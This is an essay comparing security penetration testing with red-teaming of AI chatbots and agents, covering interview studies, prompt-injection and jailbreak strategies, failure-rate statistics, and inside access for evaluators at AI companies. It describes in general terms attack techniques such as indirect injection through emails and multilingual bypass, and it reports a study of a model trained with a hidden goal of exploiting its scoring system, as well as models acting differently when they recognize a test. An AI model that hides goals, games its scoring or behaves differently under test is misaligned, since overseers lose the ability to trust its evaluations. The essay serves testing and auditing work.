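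ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the people did. In one case, a server rejected a default password and sent back the login page, but ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the response came with "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request. A person looking at a browser would have seen the mistake at once.

The comparison was small, and the professionals worked for about ten hours instead of the usual week or two. The university's IT staff also let through suspicious activity they would normally have blocked. Nobody knows how many flaws the network contained, so the scores rank the participants but don't show what share of the flaws each one found.

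The agents also ran on models from 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the results are better read as a minimum for what agents can do in late 2026 than as a current ranking. The agents' trouble with graphical pages may well have been temporary, and Lin and colleagues expected better computer-use agents to remove much of it.

Shahriar and colleagues mention that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them severe. The same model identified only about 12 of 108 known flaws when Kawakoya and colleagues had it audit each project once without written guides. These results are compatible, because a searcher who misses almost nine flaws in ten can still find many in a program as large as a browser. Agents can also repeat a search cheaply. ARTEMIS cost between $18 and $59 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for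 a professional, and the cheaper version found six valid flaws in ten hours. But a second search by the same model may well miss the same subtle flaws as the first, as two similar reviewers would.

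## Which parts of this expertise carry over to testing AI models

The online shop's customer-service chatbot can go wrong in more ways than its website can. Showing a customer someone else's order would be the same kind of flaw as the invoice bug, but the chatbot might also insult a customer or give bad advice to someone who mentions taking too many painkillers. Model red-teamers look for all of these problems. They have had much less time than software testers to work out how, because people began to attack chatbots in large numbers only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

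### The first model red-teamers

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the people most active in online discussions of how to get around chatbots' restrictions, then asked each to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester and someone who managed a cannabis farm's inventory. The researchers also asked for live demonstrations on a shared screen, much as Votipka and colleagues had done with reverse engineers.

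Participants in a study by Inie and colleagues had at least 25 names for what they did, from "prompt engineering" to "spellcasting". The researchers called it red-teaming and identified five traits. Red-teamers look for a model's limits, mean no harm, work by hand, build on one another's ideas, and accept that they often don't know why an attack works. Some of these traits reflect whom and what the researchers chose to study. People who publish their attacks openly are unlikely to be criminals, and the researchers were specifically interested in prompts written by hand.

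The interviews yielded 12 strategies, made up of 35 techniques. Broadly, participants changed the form of the language, tried to persuade the model, set a request in an imaginary world or a story, or used simple tricks such as asking again. Most of the hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack and stopped when they were satisfied with the result. Companies kept updating their models, so a technique that worked one week might fail the next, although the broader strategies lasted longer.

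A web tester would find much of this familiar. Participants relied on intuition and learned from what others posted online. One professional team began with an academic framework, then started over and collected tools the way the hobbyists on Twitter did.

Weissman's teams wrote down every suspicion before checking it, so they could say how often they had been wrong. Most of the early model red-teamers couldn't do this because they kept no organized record of their prompts and results, though many thought they should.

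### From hobby to job

By 2025, AI testing followed a more regular process, at least in companies. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with testers. Testers typically guessed at the risks, planned tests, ran them and suggested remedies. This process resembles the flaw hypothesis method, but it has no separate step for asking whether a confirmed flaw has a wider cause.

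Employers often narrowed these steps. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. Eleven participants said testing began only after developers had built the software, when any serious finding could delay the launch. On the fifth day of one test, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Eleven participants also had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the existing ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

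*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry. Twenty treated red-teaming as a search through possible prompts, and 19 tested only single messages rather than longer conversations. The study excluded projects on security exploits, so its sample can't show how many model red-teamers use security methods.

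*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account by a professional team. It draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations by a Microsoft team. Microsoft set up the team in 2018, mainly to look for conventional vulnerabilities and ways to fool older machine-learning systems, so its members could compare both kinds of work. But the lessons are the team's conclusions about its own methods, and the team doesn't say what share of the products' flaws it found.

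None of these studies gave software testers and model red-teamers the same task, so any comparison of their skills has to combine separate accounts of different people.

| Part of the work | Testing the shop's website | Testing its chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what the system is for | Place orders and follow the traffic | Find out what the chatbot can do and which records it can open |
| Choosing targets | The invoice number in the web address | Anything a customer might write, and any text the chatbot reads |
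| Recovering assumptions | "Each order has only one refund" | "The chatbot will refuse to look up other people's orders" |
| Using past failures | Look for other pages with the same missing check | Try a weakness that someone found in another company's chatbot |
| Confirming a finding | One request fetches a stranger's invoice every time | One message reveals a stranger's order in 3 of 50 conversations |

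### Learning what the system is for

Model red-teamers, like software testers, have to learn what a system can do and who depends on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a mistake matters much more when a model summarizes patients' records than when the same model helps someone write a story.

A model's abilities also determine which tests make sense. A small model may not understand text in an unusual encoding, so there is little point in trying to mislead it with one. Greater ability can bring new weaknesses. In Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which may also make them more likely to follow malicious ones.

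Most of the skill of reading code doesn't carry over. The reverse engineer who investigated id_alloc could follow all four routes through the function and prove that his suspicion was wrong. A model's weights contain no comparable function for "reply to a distressed customer", so a red-teamer mostly has to infer the model's behavior from its answers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have made progress in interpreting what happens inside models but that many problems remain open.

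Sinha and colleagues add that some ordinary software is a black box too, for example when a tester has only the compiled program. But a compiled program still contains beacons such as strings and library calls. A red-teamer can look for such beacons in the software around a model, but not in the model itself.

Red-teamers also need to learn how people use the system, but few of the participants Ren and colleagues interviewed drew on user research to decide which harms to look for. When asked whom they were protecting, participants gave vague answers that differed from person to person.

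Expert advice was not always enough. One company invited psychologists to help with an AI therapy product. Their questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them. Users also became impatient with long questionnaires, so the company shortened them. A tester who knew only the psychologists' standards could have missed these problems.

### Choosing where to attack

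Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm a failure could cause, then working backward to how an attacker could bring it about. Some of the hackers in Votipka's 2018 study worked similarly, starting from a dangerous function and tracing the code back to an input.

The idea of an attack surface also carries over. A chatbot that summarizes emails takes input from everyone who can send its user an email, not only from the user. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, which is called indirect prompt injection. This resembles the malicious customer name that does damage only when the label printer reads it. A model can also be more vulnerable through one type of input than another. Microsoft's team found one model much easier to mislead through images than through text.

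Testers can't list everything a customer might write to a model the way they can list the pages and forms in an online shop. One participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study described the search space for prompts as all possible combinations of text. Rules of thumb such as "look at new code" also have no obvious equivalent inside a model, because training can change its behavior in many areas at once.

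The rule about looking where others have tested little still applies. Of the 22 participants, 19 tested only single messages, so long conversations may be neglected, and some participants thought models were easier to mislead in them. However, most participants were academics, and companies may test long conversations more often.

Testers' incentives also affect where they look, as they do in bug bounties. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six public exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because they could easily get harmful answers there. More difficult areas may have gone untested.

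Testers' instructions can also affect the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some instructions gave testers little direction beyond making the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and divided it into subcategories. The study then tested the effect of such differences in a simulation, adapting five real sets of instructions to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts.

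Attacks succeeded more often with very broad or very specific descriptions of the harm than with moderately specific ones. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions defined the harm. The same patterns appeared when a more advanced model was both attacker and target.

The result for the level of detail is fairly strong evidence about AI attackers because the researchers varied the detail directly. The results for examples and definitions are weaker because, with only five original texts, it is hard to separate the effect of a definition from the effect of the rest of the instructions. People might also respond differently from AI attackers. Still, an exercise whose instructions mention only physical harm is unlikely to reveal much about psychological harm, whoever carries it out. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the designers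 of an exercise decide which risks it covers, much as the designers of a penetration test decide its scope.

### Recovering assumptions when nobody wrote the behavior

Searching for false assumptions carries over best to the parts of an AI product that people designed. Suppose the shop's chatbot calls a function that looks up orders. If the function checks that an order belongs to the logged-in customer, the chatbot can't use it to reveal anyone else's order, however a customer words the request. If the function returns any order and the developers have only told the chatbot to refuse requests for other customers' orders, they have assumed that it will always refuse.

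A tester can recognize this weakness from the design alone, without finding a message that defeats the refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to assume that a model given untrusted input may reveal any private information it also receives. The tester can then ask which records the model can open and for whom, as they would for a component of any other program.

Ordinary bugs in the software around a model matter too. Microsoft's team tested an AI product for processing videos and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to reach internal systems through the service. A participant in Ren and colleagues' study described how testers had reached the back end of an AI weather system and paused the sensors that supplied its data. A conventional penetration tester could have found either flaw without knowing how to mislead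 a model.

The behavior a model learns in training is different because nobody writes the line of code that decides, for example, how a chatbot answers a grieving customer. Developers choose training examples and reward some answers over others, and the training process adjusts the weights. If the chatbot then gives a cruel answer, the developers may have had no mistaken belief about grieving customers for a tester to discover. For a similar reason, Weissman considered typing errors a poor place to search for flaws.

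Developers do, however, make assumptions about training. One is that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests in English will also refuse them in other languages. Microsoft's team tested this with Phi-3.5, which had received safety training only in English, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But a participant in a study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked a model, in two languages, whether long phone use would harm their eyesight. The model answered in English that it would inevitably ruin their vision, and in Chinese that they shouldn't worry. So a tester can treat the assumption that training in one setting carries over to another as a hypothesis to test, even though it appears nowhere in the code.

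Some early red-teamers guessed about the training text instead. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study wrote formal, correctly spelled requests because he thought that badly written questions on the internet tend to get bad answers. He was still predicting a model's behavior from its origins, but those origins were the writing of millions of people rather than a development team's plans. The interview studies don't report how often red-teamers reason this way or how often their guesses are right.

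A written policy gives testers something closer to a specification. If the shop's policy forbids its chatbot from giving medical advice, a tester can look for cases the policy's writers didn't consider, such as telling a customer not to exceed the dose printed on a packet, which may or may not count as medical advice. As with the shop's refund rule, the gap is in what people wrote, so the code auditor's habit of looking for gray areas is useful.

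### Learning from past failures

Model red-teamers share their discoveries much as hackers do, and a weakness in one company's model can turn up in another's. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. A variant hunter who had read about the original case would have known to try the same attack on Google's models.

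Old failures can also return in a new version of the same system, as one did in Safari. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends repeated rounds of red-teaming to check whether updates have weakened earlier safeguards. A manager in Ren and colleagues' study, however, told testers to avoid published strategies because the engineers would already have blocked them. Software makers often leave variants of a bug unfixed, so it seems safer to rerun old attacks automatically and let people concentrate on new ones.

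Exact prompts go out of date faster than most descriptions of software bugs. A prompt may stop working after the next model update, while a rule about checking who owns a record can stay useful for decades. A tester therefore probably gains more from knowing why a group of attacks tends to work than from collecting the wording of each one.

Collections of prompts also reflect their creators' judgements about what is harmful. Ten of the 22 participants in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study reused existing collections, and few questioned the definitions in them. One selected mainly requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Other researchers who reuse his collection will also test less for fake news, perhaps without knowing why.

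The size of a test set can also be misleading. One participant found that most entries in a collection of more than 100 harmful actions were the same action in different words, so a model that passes all those tests may have passed only a few distinct ones. Another participant removed 100 prompts about copyright from a widely used test because he disagreed with how its creators had labeled them. Bug catalogs have a similar problem because they keep testers looking for familiar flaws, but with prompts, people can also disagree about what counts as a flaw.

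### Confirming a finding

If the chatbot gives a tester what looks like another customer's name and address, the address may be real or invented. The tester can find out by planting a made-up street name in a second account, as on the website, and checking whether the chatbot reveals it. Some of Inie and colleagues' participants did something similar by writing a model's hidden instructions themselves, so they could tell whether the model had really revealed them.

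But a successful attack may not work a second time. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis of the AI agent OpenClaw, points out that traditional security tests assume predictable behavior, while an AI agent's output can vary between runs. Testers therefore have to estimate how often a failure happens. If a message causes a failure with probability p each time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n separate conversations is

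1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 1 run | In 10 runs | In 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A tester who sends a message once and gets a harmless reply learns very little. Even 50 harmless replies would not rule out a failure rate of 2 percent. If 10,000 customers a month sent the shop's chatbot a message with a failure rate of 0.1 percent, about ten would get the harmful reply, but a tester who sent it 50 times would probably see none. Each failure rate also applies to only one wording, and a slightly different message could have a very different rate.

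Software testers already deal with some variation in time-based SQL injection, but they can usually identify its source and often find a more direct way to demonstrate the vulnerability. Automation helps with models because a program can repeat a prompt hundreds of times. Bullwinkel and colleagues use their own tool, PyRIT, partly for this.

Some failures are visible only across many runs. Microsoft's team tested whether an image generator reinforced gender stereotypes in the workplace by giving it prompts that mentioned, for example, a secretary and a boss without giving either one's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labeled the people in the pictures by hand. One picture of a male boss with a female secretary is not a flaw in itself, but 50 out of 50 would be evidence of bias. A conventional proof of concept demonstrates a single violation, so it does not suit this kind of finding.

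Red-teamers also have trouble explaining their findings. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team that gets a harmful answer may not know how likely the model is to give it, why the prompt produced it or which other prompts would do the same. They say software vulnerabilities are usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to rate for severity. This slightly overstates how clear-cut software vulnerabilities are, as Stenberg's change of mind about a curl bug shows.

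With models, however, people may disagree even when they know exactly what happened. Two of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' participants couldn't decide whether a model that recites song lyrics has violated copyright. Another, who was working abroad, was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. A model may also answer a dangerous request with made-up instructions. Some testers would count this as a successful attack because the model did not refuse, and others would count only instructions that work. Two teams could therefore report very different success rates for the same answers.

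Many teams use another AI model to judge the answers, since nobody can read millions of conversations. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experience, AI judges work well for simple tasks such as recognizing hate speech, but judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons requires human experts. One of the 22 participants in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study found that AI judges could give different scores to the same prompt. Eight participants included some human evaluation, and none had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

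It also matters who triggers the failure. If an attacker spends an hour coaxing a chatbot into an insult, only the attacker sees it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same answer is probably worse when an ordinary customer gets it by accident. Software testers tend to look for what a determined attacker could do, so they may need to adjust to testing a chatbot with messages that someone lonely, confused or upset would send.

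### When a fix leaves the weakness in place

With the corrected refund check, no single request can push the shop's recorded total above the payment. Developers who train a chatbot to refuse a request have no comparable guarantee, because the model may refuse the versions they test and accept the same request in another form. Researchers have also shown, in theory and in experiments, that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, some prompt will elicit it, provided the prompt can be long enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret these results to mean that safety training makes such answers harder to obtain but not impossible.

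Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has dealt with unfixable flaws before. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general remedy, so the industry fixes known attacks where it can, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds further layers of protection. They suggest treating a weakness such as prompt injection as a class and recording each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it, as databases of software vulnerabilities already do. A client who reads that a team has blocked one attack would then see that the class remains unfixed.

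Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models for the same reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that prompt injection will eventually resemble the buffer overflow, a memory error that was a major problem in the early 2000s. Better design has since made it much less of a threat, without eliminating it. The comparison is encouraging, but programmers could often prevent buffer overflows with an explicit length check, and nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a sentence is an instruction.

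Some flaws are best fixed in the software around the model. If a shop's order system gives its chatbot access only to the current customer's orders, a customer may still persuade the chatbot to look up a stranger's order, but the request will fail. Permission settings can't prevent cruel remarks or bad advice in this way, because the harm is in the words themselves. The shop could filter out certain topics or pass some conversations to a person, but filters can make mistakes.

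### Is model red-teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a specialized form of the red-teaming that security professionals already do. They compare it to the adjustments those professionals made for cloud services and internet-connected devices. An attacker will use the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or an outdated video program, so a team that tests only one of them will miss attacks. They also think model red-teamers could borrow established practices, such as describing a realistic attacker, agreeing on rules before a test and coordinating who tells whom about a flaw. They note that some AI researchers have celebrated getting a model to produce information without asking whether anyone could find it with a web search.

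In a comparison of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red-teaming, none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning for or exploiting ordinary software flaws. This is good evidence that the two research communities work separately, but weaker evidence that practitioners do, since Microsoft's team does both kinds of red-teaming. It also doesn't show that combined teams find more vulnerabilities.

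Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI systems are different in kind from software. Its supporters want separate bounty programs and reporting centers for AI flaws. They fear that applying cybersecurity's methods would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to defining the system too narrowly. They regard red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds a product, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI. It should then continue through design, data collection, development and use until the product is retired, and involve lawyers, ethicists and managers as well as engineers. A penetration tester, by contrast, accepts the client's scope and does not usually ask whether the client should have built the system.

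The interview studies give this view some support. Ren and colleagues' participants met resistance partly because they tested at the end, when changes were expensive. In one project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. A better method for finding flaws would not have given the six more authority to report them. Ren and colleagues recommend earlier testing and more research with users, but did not measure whether either improves results.

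Testing AI models can also harm the testers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) compares the work with content moderation, where workers look at disturbing material. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. One participant said her company had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women because managers considered the women less likely to quit. Software testers complain of boredom after a few days, but they rarely need protection from the material they see.

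The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red-teamers to learn from cybersecurity's decades of experience. Sinha and colleagues want security teams to consult psychologists, sociologists and chemists, and to offer support to testers who see disturbing content. Feffer, who co-wrote the Sinha paper, also led the 2024 review, which warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures people.

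They still differ on how much of the work security methods can cover, and the answer probably depends on the harm. A good penetration tester has most of the skills needed to find out whether the shop's chatbot can leak an order, but needs to learn how models respond to hostile text. For the customer who has taken too many painkillers, the tester can still plan the trials, repeat them and keep proper records. They might find that 3 of 50 replies fail to mention emergency help, but someone with medical training would have to judge whether the other 47 were safe.

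## What a tester gains and loses by knowing the design

Someone at the company already knows much of what an outside penetration tester spends time working out. Happe and Cito found that testers routinely have to guess a system's requirements, architecture, accepted inputs and expected output. For example, a tester could spend an afternoon probing a shop's website to work out whether warehouse staff should see refund history, or could ask the shop for its access rules.

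The interviewees overwhelmingly recommended moving from black-box towards white-box testing. They expected this to let them cover more of the system and to save time, and therefore money.

### What clients can hand over

Clients commonly tell web testers which technologies an application uses, and many switch off firewalls and request limits. Trying 10,000 likely names for hidden pages takes almost three hours at a limit of one request per second. If the client lifts the limit and the server can answer 100 requests per second, it takes less than two minutes.

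Testers of industrial equipment coordinate closely with their clients but can still lack information they need. Many of these systems use proprietary protocols, which the testers have to reverse engineer before they can attack anything. Happe and Cito report that testers frequently run out of time and have to give up. The supplier presumably has a description of the protocol, which could have saved the testers days of work.

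Yet pure source-code reviews are rare because they cost too much. White-box testing can still save money, as the interviewees claim, because a tester can look something up in the source without reading all of it. If the shop's program has 200,000 lines and an auditor reads 200 an hour, a full review takes 1,000 hours. A tester who already suspects the refund check can search for the function that pays refunds and read 20 lines. Access to the source probably saves the most money when the tester has a specific question.

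A client that wants to test its own defenders still has a good reason to tell the testers nothing about the design. But a black-box test can make a system look safer than it is, because the tester may have only a week, while a criminal may have a year or help from a former employee.

### Insiders and their assumptions

In Votipka's 2018 interview study, in-house testers could ask developers how a program worked and notice flawed assumptions that an outsider would miss. But their closeness to the developers could also lead them to share those assumptions.

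A tester can both gain and lose from the same conversation with a developer. Suppose an in-house tester asks why a shop's program compares each refund only with the original payment, and the developer replies that an order can have only one refund. The tester now knows an assumption that an outsider would have to infer. If they test it by trying a second refund, they find the flaw. If they accept the answer as fact, they move on, and may be less likely to try a second refund later than someone who never asked.

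An outsider doesn't inherit the developers' beliefs about the program. The hacker who imagined a program's specification and wrote his own version had to make every decision himself, so he could decide differently from the developers.

A team can get some of both advantages by testing from outside before it learns the design. For example, two testers could attack the shop for a day and write down every suspicion, as Weissman's teams did, before they read the design or speak to the developers. They would then have to explain why each suspicion was wrong before crossing it out, which makes it harder for a confident developer to talk them out of one. The reverse order doesn't work, because testers can't forget a design they have already read.

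### Source code and outside tests compared

In Finifter and Wagner's study of nine websites, a reviewer who read the source code found 52 flaws that an automated scanner working without it missed. Because one was a person and the other a program, we can't tell how much of the difference came from access to the source. A skilled person without the source might have found many of those 52 flaws too.

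A fairer experiment would give similar testers the same program and the same number of hours, and randomly choose which of them get the source code. This is practical, since Yu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 40 penetration testers to measure the effect of an AI agent. Until someone runs one for source code, the case for white-box testing of software rests mainly on practitioners' experience. That experience is some evidence, but testers have an obvious reason to prefer the arrangement that makes their work easier.

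### What "design" means for an AI model

A code auditor with a program's full source can often work out exactly what it will do. A red-teamer with a model's weights has everything the model learned, but can't read the weights like code. Several other kinds of information about the model can be more useful.

| Part of the design | What it consists of | A suspicion it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
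| Instructions | Text that the developers place before each conversation | Two rules conflict, and a customer can choose which one wins |
| Tools and permissions | Functions the model can call, and what they allow | Only the model's good behavior prevents a harmful action |
| Filters | Separate programs that block certain messages or replies | The same request gets through in another language |
| Behavior policy | The company's account of how the model should act | The writers forgot a kind of customer or request |
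| Training data and methods | The examples the model learned from, and what earned a reward | The model learned a habit that the examples contained by accident |
| Weights and internal activity | The learned numbers, and the calculations behind a reply | The model distinguishes between cases that its answers treat alike |

Developers write the instructions, permissions and policies and choose the filters, so testers can examine these much as they would other software. Testers can draw the firmest conclusions from the permissions code, as with the chatbot's order lookup.

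Instructions are weaker evidence, because a model may not follow them. Information about training is an even weaker guide to any one reply, but it can suggest problems that appear nowhere else in the design. The weights determine the model's replies, apart from any randomness in word selection, but are the hardest part to interpret.

"Full access" to a model may mean different things. A tester who has the weights but no description of the model's tools might find a clever way to mislead the model and never learn that the tools allow something far worse.

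### A worked example: a model that pays refunds

Suppose the shop replaces its refund page with a language model. Customers describe the problem, and the model looks up the order and calls a function that pays the refund. Its instructions allow it to refund up to 100 euros for damaged goods. It has to pass larger claims to an employee.

| Access | What the tester has | What they might suspect | How they can check |
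|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A customer account | Two small claims can get around the limit | Claim 90 euros twice for an order of 180 |
| Grey-box | Also the instructions, and a description of the tools and filters | The payment function doesn't enforce the limit | Call the function directly in a test copy |
| White-box | Also the code, training data and weights | The model learned to give in to a certain threat | Search the training data, then compare claims with and without the threat |

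A black-box tester doesn't know the limit. If it is a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,000 and the model always gives the same answer to the same claim, the tester can find it with ten claims by halving the range each time. But the model may refuse a claim for 80 euros and pay an identical one an hour later, so the tester has to repeat each step.

If both claims for 90 euros succeed, the tester has found a flaw without inside information. If the second fails, they can't tell whether the model or the payment function blocked it. The difference matters because a more persuasive message might change the model's reply but wouldn't affect a check in the function.

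Suppose a grey-box tester reads in the design documents that the function accepts any amount up to the price of the order. The limit of 100 euros then exists only in the model's instructions. The tester can report this weakness before sending any messages, and the shop can move the limit into the function.

The tester could also spend days measuring how often customers can persuade the model to pay more. If the shop is going to fix the function anyway, that time is better spent testing what the permissions don't show, such as whether the model accepts false claims about damage.

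**With the training data and weights.** Suppose the shop trained the model on 20,000 old customer conversations. A tester searches them and finds that employees usually paid when customers threatened to dispute the charge with their bank. The model may have learned to do the same. To find out, the tester sends 100 claims with the threat and the same 100 without it. If the model wrongly pays 12 of the claims with the threat and 2 of the others, the suspicion looks right. If there is no difference, the model probably didn't learn the habit, however common it was in the old conversations.

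With the weights, a tester can also calculate which small changes to a message would make a payment more likely, and have a program use those calculations to search for an effective attack. This can work much better than guessing. But the result may be a string of nonsense that the shop's filter would block, so the tester still has to try it on the finished product.

### Arguments for deeper access to AI models

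*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that testers with access to a model's weights could make stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity and retrain copies of it. At the time, most outside testers of leading models could only send messages and read the replies. The paper also asked for "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests. This would help testers decide what to try.

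*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument from the model to the whole company. It calls for auditors to see training processes, records of decisions and how a company uses its computing power, and to interview staff. One reason it gives is the risk of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. An auditor who judged the shop's whole system after testing only its model would make this error, because the test would miss the payment function.

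Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and say that nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

Timing is another reason to give testers inside access. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three objections to this practice. Serious harm can happen while a company uses a model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently during it. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers,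 adds that some recent incidents arose long before the final version existed, so testing that version could not have caught them.

A company can give testers deeper access without letting its secrets outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that evaluators who work inside a company can see more while the company keeps stronger security controls.

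These works aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Stephen Casper is an author of the 2024 paper, the GovAI paper and the one by Brundage and colleagues. The last also has authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now assess AI companies from inside. The arguments may still be right, and the people who do these assessments know most about what they lack.

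### A small test of access

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic compared access levels on a very small scale in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed to discover it.

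Only the team without access failed, as one would expect if access helps, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. Searching the training data was also unusually rewarding, because the researchers had written documents about the scoring errors for the experiment and included them in the data. In ordinary training data, the cause of a problem may be spread over thousands of examples that look harmless.

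The evidence on access to AI models is therefore thin. It suggests that inside information can reveal a problem that just exchanging messages with the model does not, at least when someone has planted it. It doesn't show how many more flaws a typical red team would find with it, or which kind of access would help most for the same money.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to give outsiders access to their systems without waiting for such measurements. In a trial in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the trial.

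In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. The six evaluators have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details from their reports but can't veto their conclusions.

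OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company, each with a limited task.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Main question | Access or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
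| METR | Did the company's tests miss misbehavior in its largest reinforcement-learning run? | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of its behavior |
| Transluce | How good are the company's own alignment tests? | A few models and selected tests for six weeks |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internal activity reveal about its training? | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

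These tasks involve different meanings of "design". METR can look for bad habits during the model's reinforcement learning, and Goodfire studies the model's internal activity. Transluce's task is closer to reviewing another tester's work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff don't have access comparable to an employee's. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the program falls short of Altman's promise. Several AI safety researchers make the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

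The complaint is fair in that the access is narrower than what was promised. It is harder to say whether the narrower access is enough, because that depends on the question. An outside tester may need little more than the tests, the models and the transcripts to judge whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, but checking whether OpenAI follows its own rules requires the freedom to examine things the company did not point out. Transluce's staff were to begin in early December, so there are no results to judge yet.

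### Knowing more and publishing less

Someone outside the company who finds a flaw in a public chatbot can show everyone the conversation, while an evaluator inside the company may have much better evidence but be unable to publish it.

This happened with the first large report after Anthropic's announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without seeing it, outsiders can't check whether they would have chosen the same one. By contrast, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text, nothing the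 companies removed from the four-company report earlier in the year was important to its conclusions.

In the November report, the evaluators relied mostly on evidence they could not have obtained from outside. This suggests that inside access can matter, although the report wasn't a search for flaws.

Evaluators at OpenAI have accepted other limits. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Being able to ask a developer is a great advantage for an in-house tester, but under this rule some of what the tester learns that way may be left out of the public report.

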